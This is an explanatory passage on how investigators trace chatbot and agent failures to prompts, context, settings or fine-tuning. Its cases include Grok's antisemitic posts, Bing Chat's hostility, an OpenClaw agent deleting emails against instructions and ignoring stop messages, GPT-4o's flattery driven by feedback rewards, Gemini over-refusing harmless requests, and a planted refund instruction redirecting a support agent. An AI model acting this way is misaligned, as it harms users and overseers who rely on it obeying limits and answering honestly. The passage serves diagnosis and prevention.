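A bot can mirror a user's tone without changing the content of its answer. In one conversation from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok. Grok swore back and correctly explained that heat alters the proteins in muscle. A hostile political thread also supplies claims that the bot could agree with. An ablation should therefore score tone and agreement separately, since different lines of the instructions may cause each.

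The lines xAI blamed are mostly about persona and style, and instructions of that kind changed activations most in Usama and Chang's experiment. Safety prompts changed activations little, but they did reach the network, since a simple classifier could detect the instructions at every layer of the models. Those models were far smaller than Grok, so the comparison is loose.

Anyone who wants to repeat xAI's test needs the raw text of the threads. thezvi warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may leave out the words that produced the reply. People also share the worst examples, so a collection of screenshots can't be used to estimate how often Grok behaved this way.

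### The "politically incorrect" line

Many reports blamed a different instruction. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described it on the morning of 8 July, before most people had seen the Hitler posts. xAI had changed the system prompt to instruct Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are substantiated. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts the results, noticed that the same changes had removed some instructions to be cautious about X posts and search results.

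The two instructions came from different places, but their wording is similar enough to cause confusion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, for example, describes Grok praising Hitler "after being told to be 'politically incorrect'".

| | Published change | Appended lines |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Politically incorrect claims are fine if substantiated; media viewpoints are biased | Be blunt, mirror the post, reply like an engaging human |
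| Went live | 6 or 7 July, depending on the report | About 11 pm Pacific, 7 July |
| Public at the time | Yes | No |
| Blamed by xAI | No | Yes |

The two changes came within about a day of each other, so their effects can't be separated by timing alone. Separating them requires testing four versions of the prompt: with neither change, with each alone, and with both. xAI's statement does not mention the published line, and the company presumably ran its ablation with that line in place. If so, the three lines may have had their effect only in combination with it, like the pair in bot A.

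One piece of evidence favours xAI. On 15 July, according to The Decoder, the company restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so it evidently believed that the line was safe without the others. By then, though, it had also rebuilt parts of the system and added new checks.

### Was the cause independent of the model?

xAI's statement calls the faulty update "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". In a narrow sense, this means that the update changed code and text and left the weights alone. That is probably true. xAI reported that no other service using its Grok models was affected, and thezvi relays users' reports that the private Grok tab behaved normally while the public bot did not. If both ran the same weights, the difference has to lie in the configuration, but xAI did not say whether they did.

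xAI's ablation shows that the three lines were needed to cause the failure in Grok's model. It compared H_with[M] with H_without[M], where M is Grok's model and H is the harness with or without the lines. Because xAI tested only one model, the ablation doesn't support the broader sense in which many readers will take the phrase, that the model had nothing to do with the failure and any chatbot would have reacted the same way. Testing whether the lines would have been enough for another model requires running H_with[M′], with a different model M′ in the same harness, and nobody seems to have published that test. Haiku followed Mason's commit rule and Gemini ignored it, so the result shouldn't be assumed.

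Musk contradicted the broad reading on the day the statement came out. He wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because too much "garbage" was entering at the level of the foundation model (roughly, the base model), and he promised that the next one would be better. The remark is somewhat credible because it goes against the company's interest. But Musk offered no measurements, and he was discussing the general difficulty of steering Grok's politics, so the remark doesn't show how much the weights contributed on 8 July. Three days before the statement, he had written that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", a tendency that could have come from either the mirroring line or fine-tuning.

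Some observers doubted that a prompt could cause this. thezvi was very confident that the same edit would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected fine-tuning. But that judgement came before 12 July and was about the published "politically incorrect" line. It may not hold for an instruction to mirror hostile posts, which is much more dangerous.

Walls proposed that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch. Read sets out the reasoning in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*. Early in the episode, the bot answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts before giving an opinion. Both behaviours suggest a model that identifies with its owner. An early switch is conceivable because xAI launched Grok 4 late on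 9 July, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025) reports. But a retrieved post by Musk could have led any model to give the Epstein reply, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* names Grok 3 as the source of the antisemitic posts. Only xAI's logs could establish which model was running. If Walls is right, the weights changed shortly before the failure and xAI's account omits that change, though its ablation could still be correct for the newer model.

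CNN gave Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini the same request to answer in an extremist's voice, and only Grok complied. This suggests that Grok's default was easier to override. But this was a single request, and each chatbot answered under its own company's hidden prompt, so the test compared the products rather than the models alone.

In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a broader comparison of how well six models detect and counter antisemitic and extremist claims. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* gives the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. A model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it complied. With scores this far apart, the six models would probably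 not all have reacted to the three lines in the same way. Llama's low score also suggests that Grok may not have been the only model at risk. But the ADL tested the models between August and October 2025, after xAI had launched Grok 4, and without the July instructions.

xAI's account is also silent on what Musk's improvement of 4 July had changed. US senators asked about it that month. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) wanted to know whether the evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs in the model.

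So the narrow claim is probably right, but the broad one has no support. An outsider could test the broad claim cheaply by adding the eleven lines to the published Grok prompt of that date, running several models with it on a set of hostile threads, and counting the failures. Mason's experiments, which used about 19,000 calls to four models, cost $69.

### Forty-one political questions

The New York Times ran the closest thing to a public test of Grok's prompts. According to The Decoder, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The prompt varied while the model, as far as outsiders can tell, stayed the same, which is the reverse of the test missing from the July dispute.

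One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a part of the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Other summaries are less precise about this shift. The Decoder, for example, writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on such topics, which would mean the prompts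 had little effect there. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* agrees with FlowingData and adds that the gap between topics grew.

The movement was also unsteady. According to heise, xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and the company reversed the update days later. The changes also differed between social questions. On 8 July Grok's answer was that the number of genders is potentially infinite, and by 11 July it was that there are two.

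The Times treats the leftward answers as a sign of how little control Musk has. Another explanation is that the prompts never specified a political direction. They instructed Grok to distrust the media and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and how that affected its answers on abortion or taxes depended on its training. Either way, the same few sentences moved some answers left and others right, so nobody could have predicted the result by reading them.

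As a control, the reporters also used the version xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the prompts account for most of the slant on survey questions. The model may still have contributed to the July posts, because a model can be neutral on a questionnaire and still be easy to lead in a hostile thread. Replaying the published prompt for 8 July could not have reproduced the posts, since the lines xAI blamed were never in the public files.

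Some of these shifts may be chance, because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that separates real changes from ordinary variation:

1. Ask a fixed set of questions several times before and after the suspected change.
2. Convert each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the vectors for each period and measure how similar the two averages are.
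4. For each question, shuffle the replies from both periods together, split them at random and measure the similarity again. Do this many times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are as dissimilar as the real one, conclude that something changed.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of system prompts. In some pairs, the second prompt made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that. Although the questions were about politics in general, the test classified at least 98% of the pairs correctly on each of three models. With Grok 4's real system prompt, the test flagged all 37 altered versions and none of the 13 unaltered ones.

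The test needs no access to the prompt, so journalists and regulators could run it every week. It doesn't reveal the direction of a change, and either new weights or a new prompt would trigger it. At the 5% threshold, someone who monitors twenty topics should expect about one false alarm per round.

### Hidden changes to the user's request

A product can also alter the user's message before the model receives it. Suppose somebody asks an image generator for a medieval king, and the software adds a phrase asking for people of varied ethnicity. The user sees a strange picture and blames the model, but the model has followed its instructions. Ablating the system prompt wouldn't reveal the cause, because the added phrase isn't in it.

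Google's Gemini app is the best-known suspected case. In February 2024, three weeks after launching a feature that generated images of people, Google paused it because some pictures were historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that named a specific kind of person or a historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

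Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote "tuned", which could mean that the software added words to users' requests, or that Google further trained either Imagen 2, the image model, or the chat model that passed requests to it. An engineer with access could check for added words by logging the text that reached Imagen 2 and comparing it with what the user typed. If words had been added, sending the user's original text straight to Imagen 2 would show whether the pictures came out right without them.

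The refusals need a separate test. Raghavan described the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying AI models, yet wrote that "the model" had grown more cautious over time. If that caution came from further training, deleting every hidden phrase would not have stopped the refusals.

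## Testing the context, memory, tools and settings

If a failure began in a search result, an old message or a changed setting, testers won't find the cause by removing lines from the system prompt. These sources are harder to test than the prompt because retrieved text and history differ from one reply to the next. The method is still to change one thing, replay the failure and count how often it recurs.

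### Replaying a failure with one part changed

After measuring the failure rate with the recovered context unchanged, investigators make the changes in the table one at a time.

| Change | If the failure stops, suspect | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the retrieved text | A search result, web page or thread | Put the documents back one at a time |
| Clear the memory | A note from an earlier conversation | Put the notes back one at a time |
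| Turn the tools off | A tool's output, or the model's decision to use the tool | Leave the tool on but return harmless output |
| Keep only the last few messages | Something in the earlier messages, or their length | Replace them with neutral text of the same length |
| Put back history that the harness cut or condensed | The step that shortens the history | Put back only the missing instruction |
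| Restore the old settings | Reasoning effort, temperature or routing | Restore one setting at a time |

If no single change makes a difference, the remaining suspects are the system prompt, the weights, or two parts acting together.

The follow-up tests matter because removing a component usually changes more than one thing. Turning off a search tool also removes the tool's description from the context, and clearing the memory also shortens the context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least three versions in any test of memory. An investigator could run the product with the user's own notes, with no notes, and with somebody else's notes of the same length. If the failure occurs only with the user's own notes, their content caused it.

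Symptoms can suggest where to start. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) hid an agent's stored observations from its model, and the number of tasks in which the agent repeatedly looked up things it had already found rose from 14 to 48. So an agent that keeps repeating itself may well have lost part of its history.

Agents take many steps, and a complete rerun can go differently for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run fixed up to one decision, changes only what the model sees at that point, and compares the decisions.

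Investigators can't always tell which decision to test. In an example from Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the harmful action, but the agent settled on it one step earlier. Shah finds that step by rerunning the agent many times from each point, keeping everything before that point unchanged. Suppose reruns from the lookup end in a refund 40% of the time, reruns from the decision also 40%, and reruns from the refund itself 100%. Rerunning from the lookup changes the outcome only because it also reruns the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which a rerun can still change the outcome, which here is the decision. An investigator would then delete the planted instruction at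 that step and see whether the refunds stop. Shah has validated the rule only on small artificial cases with a known cause.

All of this assumes that the replay is faithful to the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued each copy with a fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but at the higher of two tool-failure rates, the copies of 20 states behaved differently from the original run. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Investigators should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, not just with other replays. Models on a company's servers rarely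 replay exactly, even at temperature 0, so for those models investigators have to compare failure rates.

An agent's actions also change files and accounts, so an investigator who removes an action from the agent's history has to reverse its effects too. For example, if the agent deleted a folder and the investigator removes the deletion from the history without restoring the folder, the test puts the agent in a situation that never occurred.

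Testers can also replay a conversation and change only the label showing a message's source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues gave models a wrong claim labelled either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from another source. So a chatbot may stick to a bad answer through a long thread partly because the answer is labelled as its own.

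### Grok 4's searches

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after its bot's antisemitic posts of July 2025, and users soon noticed two odd habits that involved its search tool.

When a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none. The search returned a viral meme about an earlier failure, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok 4 treated the meme as information about itself, and this influenced its answer. xAI's statement of 15 July, which Willison quotes, mentions only "undesirable results", but Willison refers to a "Hitler surname problem".

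An investigator could test this by asking the question with search turned off. If Grok then replies that it has no surname, the failure depended on retrieved text. Asking again with search on but the meme filtered out would show whether other pages have the same effect. The investigator has to save the original search results with the reply, because the same search may return different pages a week later.

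A question about Grok's opinions set off a similar loop. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok's displayed reasoning stated that it had no personal opinions but that a search might help. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, found 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". Gizmodo reports that Jeremy Howard, the data scientist who first spotted the habit, got the same answer after Grok consulted 35 web pages and 29 of Musk's posts.

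Users then informally tested Grok by varying the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok didn't search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. Repeating the original question didn't always give the same result. For one user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

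The displayed searches are good evidence that Grok looked for Musk's opinion, but weaker evidence that his posts determined the answer. An investigator could test this by replacing his posts with ones that take the other side and checking whether the answer changes. Neither xAI's statement nor these users' reports include such a test.

No known instruction directed Grok to consult Musk. Willison got it to print its system prompt, which called for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so turned to Musk's views when asked for an opinion. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes another trace consistent with this guess, which includes the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is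 considered". xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

xAI fixed both problems by adding instructions. One required Grok's answers to come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

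A fix in the prompt doesn't mean that the prompt was at fault. The Decoder reports that on 13 July, xAI's published prompt contained a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So by xAI's own account, the habit came at least partly from the model's weights. The search tool supplied the text, and the new instructions were meant to suppress a habit that xAI had not yet trained away.

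### Bing Chat and long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Within days, some of them got emotional or hostile replies. Prakash (2023) reports that Bing told a Washington Post reporter it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned it was talking to a journalist. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that a conversation with Bing had left him unable to sleep, according to GeekWire.

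Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, linked the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suspected two causes: a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored users' tone. Microsoft thought the mirroring took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic and the software cleared the context. By Microsoft's figures, most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the limit inconvenienced relatively few users.

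The limit was a sensible emergency measure, but it couldn't show which of Microsoft's two explanations was right, because a five-turn chat gives the model little time to lose track and a user little time to provoke it. Separating the two explanations takes four sets of replayed chats: short neutral, short hostile, long neutral and long hostile. If only the hostile chats go wrong, whatever their length, the user's tone is the main cause. Length alone doesn't explain the Post's example very well, since Bing's outburst apparently came after only several questions.

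Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Thirty turns is twice the length at which the company had first reported trouble, so it had presumably changed something else in the meantime. One known change is that, soon after introducing the limit, Microsoft let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers in a new setting.

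How much the model contributed is uncertain. Bing used a version of OpenAI's language model "customized for search", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, and Microsoft's posts don't compare it with any other model. Mirroring a user's tone could easily be a tendency in the model's weights that long conversations brought out. Lu and colleagues later found similar drift in Llama 3.3 70B. Replaying the same long chats on another model would have shown how much of the behaviour was specific to Bing's model.

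### An instruction lost from a long session

Harnesses can also cause problems when they summarize a long conversation, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a case on 23 February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows her telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer and killed the processes.

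Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

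Yue said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She was less sure about another possible cause, which was that she had missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she tried to remove them all from the agent's files before the incident.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, because those were new. The harness may have held them back until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. Telling which happened would require the logs. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that, according to readers, OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot was just that word.

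Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. The researchers saved 20 sessions at that point and continued each one with five different messages, such as "keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

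The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the rate fell to 13 in 100.

These results support Yue's explanation, but her agent may have used a different model, and the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries. The 13 remaining cases also show that losing the instruction was only part of the problem. In some of them, the model wrote its own approval and acted on it, or asked for permission while already deleting emails. Both the model and a harness that allowed deletion without a separate confirmation contributed to those failures.

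Wang and colleagues didn't continue any session past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so session length could have mattered too. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested length separately. GLM-5.1 never broke a company rule that was visible in its context, even in a history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is good evidence that the missing instruction caused the violations, though 5,900 tokens is short for a real agent.

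A language model usually writes the summary, so Chen also tested whether the choice of model matters. The table shows how often each of three models broke a rule after reading summaries written by each of the three, with 15 trials per combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

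The summariser and the agent both affect how often the rule is broken, though Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. The summariser has a large effect, since GLM's summaries kept violations low for all three agents. But when both were given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of trials and Claude in 33%. The samples are small, but a gap of 60 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

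Where an instruction is placed also affects whether the agent follows it after compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules in the system message, which the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, and by 45 when it was a memory entry in the conversation. Yue had given her instruction in the chat. An investigator who finds an instruction in the log still has to check whether it was in the context when the agent acted.

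### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The best-documented failure of history and settings was a loss of quality, not offensive output. For about six weeks in spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had become worse at its work. Anthropic published unusually precise details of the causes, so the case is useful for studying any kind of failure. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

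| Change | Active in 2026 | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

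The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company restored the higher default.

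The bug came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The model then kept editing files without a record of its reasons. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits faster.

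Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the harm to the combination of this line and other prompt changes, so testing the line alone might not have revealed it.

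### Why the causes were hard to see

From the outside, these problems looked like one general decline that came and went. Someone who had set the effort to high by hand would not have noticed the change of 4 March, and someone who finished every session in one sitting would not have encountered the bug. A user with the default settings and long breaks had both problems from 26 March to 7 April. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, before the length limit caused a new problem. The combined complaints therefore matched no single change. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

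Sorting complaints by date, model, effort setting and idle time would have helped find the cause. Comparing Claude Code with the API, which none of the changes affected, would also have helped. If a task had gone well through the API but badly in Claude Code, with the same model and effort setting, the harness would probably have been the cause.

Anthropic's checks missed the three causes for different reasons. Its tests did show a small loss from the effort setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right that internal tests and staff use failed to catch any of the three.

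The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a new session each time would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One affected how an internal version handled queued messages, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff were often using a version without the bug. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

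Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open on the day of writing and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. Tests should reflect how long people leave a product open, which Anthropic could have learned from its own usage records.

The length limit passed the evaluations because they were too narrow, but small losses are hard to measure even with broader ones. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 67%. An 80% chance of detecting the drop requires about 3,800 independent attempts with each version of the prompt. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but a few dozen trials are almost certainly too few to detect the drop.

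### What users could check

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which didn't publish the underlying data, but some outside evidence supports it. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the three causes, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in the analysis. Session records like these can show when behaviour changed, but finding the cause still requires replays.

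Other outside evidence is weaker. A Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and that a script written to counteract them improved the output. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five failures at once, including some the user blamed on training, so the improvement doesn't show which one mattered.

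Users also pointed to a possible cause that Anthropic's report doesn't discuss. Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Only the detailed logs show when this happens, so someone who believes they are testing Opus may partly be testing Haiku.

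## Testing the fine-tuning

If a failure persists after investigators restore the old prompt, memory, tools and settings, the weights are probably the cause. Investigators can easily mistake a behavior learned in fine-tuning for a prompt fault, because certain prompts can strengthen or hide it.

### Telling a fine-tuning fault from a prompt fault

The most direct test is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Testers run an old and a new checkpoint under the same system prompt, with the same messages and settings, and count the failures. If only the new one fails, the training between them introduced the failure. To find when it appeared, they test a checkpoint halfway between the two, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. With 64 checkpoints this takes about six rounds, provided the behaviour persists once it appears.

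Developers also train models under particular system prompts, such as one that sets a personality. Testers can measure how often the behaviour occurs before and after training, with and without that prompt.

| With the training prompt | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Unchanged | The model learned the behaviour for that prompt only |
| More frequent | More frequent by a similar factor | The training changed the model's default |
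| Unchanged | More frequent | Some other part of the training is responsible |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The fault is probably in the configuration |

The second row follows from the earlier odds formula, in which a prompt multiplies the odds set by the model's training. Suppose a word appears in 1% of answers with the prompt and 0.01% without it. If training triples the underlying odds, the word will appear in about 3% of answers with the prompt and 0.03% without it. Users without the prompt will hardly notice, though the word is three times as common for them too.

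Once investigators know that training caused the behaviour, they can search the example answers for it and check whether any reward signal favoured it. To check a reward signal, they compare the scores it gives to pairs of answers to the same task, one with the behaviour and one without. Outsiders rarely have the records needed for this, but they can sometimes compare dated versions of a model through the API if the company still offers the old one.

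### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

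Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The quick fix drew attention to the wrong cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an "antidote". Willison compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI then confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, even though it closely resembles the mirroring instruction that xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

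A line that was in the prompt before the update can't by itself explain why behaviour changed afterwards, but it could still have made the new weights behave worse than they would have under a plainer prompt. Finding out would require running the old and new weights with and without the line, and OpenAI reports no such test in its accounts.

#### How several harmless changes added up

OpenAI develops many small changes to training separately, tests each one, and then combines them into a single updated model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

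OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 point above a flattering one. Change A adds a signal that prefers the flattering answer by 0.6 points, and change B adds one that prefers it by 0.5. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

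| Signals used in training | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.0 |
| Main signal and A | 0.4 |
| Main signal and B | 0.5 |
| All three | −0.1 |

Someone who tests A and B separately will find that the honest answer still wins both times. With both in place, the flattering answer wins by a little, and training then repeatedly makes flattering answers more likely. A tester who recorded the size of the honest answer's lead in the separate tests, not just which answer won, would have seen that A and B each cut it by at least half.

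The published accounts agree that user feedback mattered, but differ on whether it was enough on its own. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Only the longer post describes a combination of changes. An ablation of the training would settle this. The company would train the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs, which costs far more than deleting lines from a prompt. OpenAI has not published such an ablation for this update.

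The configuration may also have contributed. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

#### Why the review missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could affect a release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but this fault affected people making ordinary requests.

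OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, which were also one of the measures in the A/B test. If users reward flattery, that bias raises both the training score and the test result.

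OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before release, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since made personality problems grounds for blocking a release.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, OpenAI had the information, but its review had no way to use it.

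#### What the rollback restored

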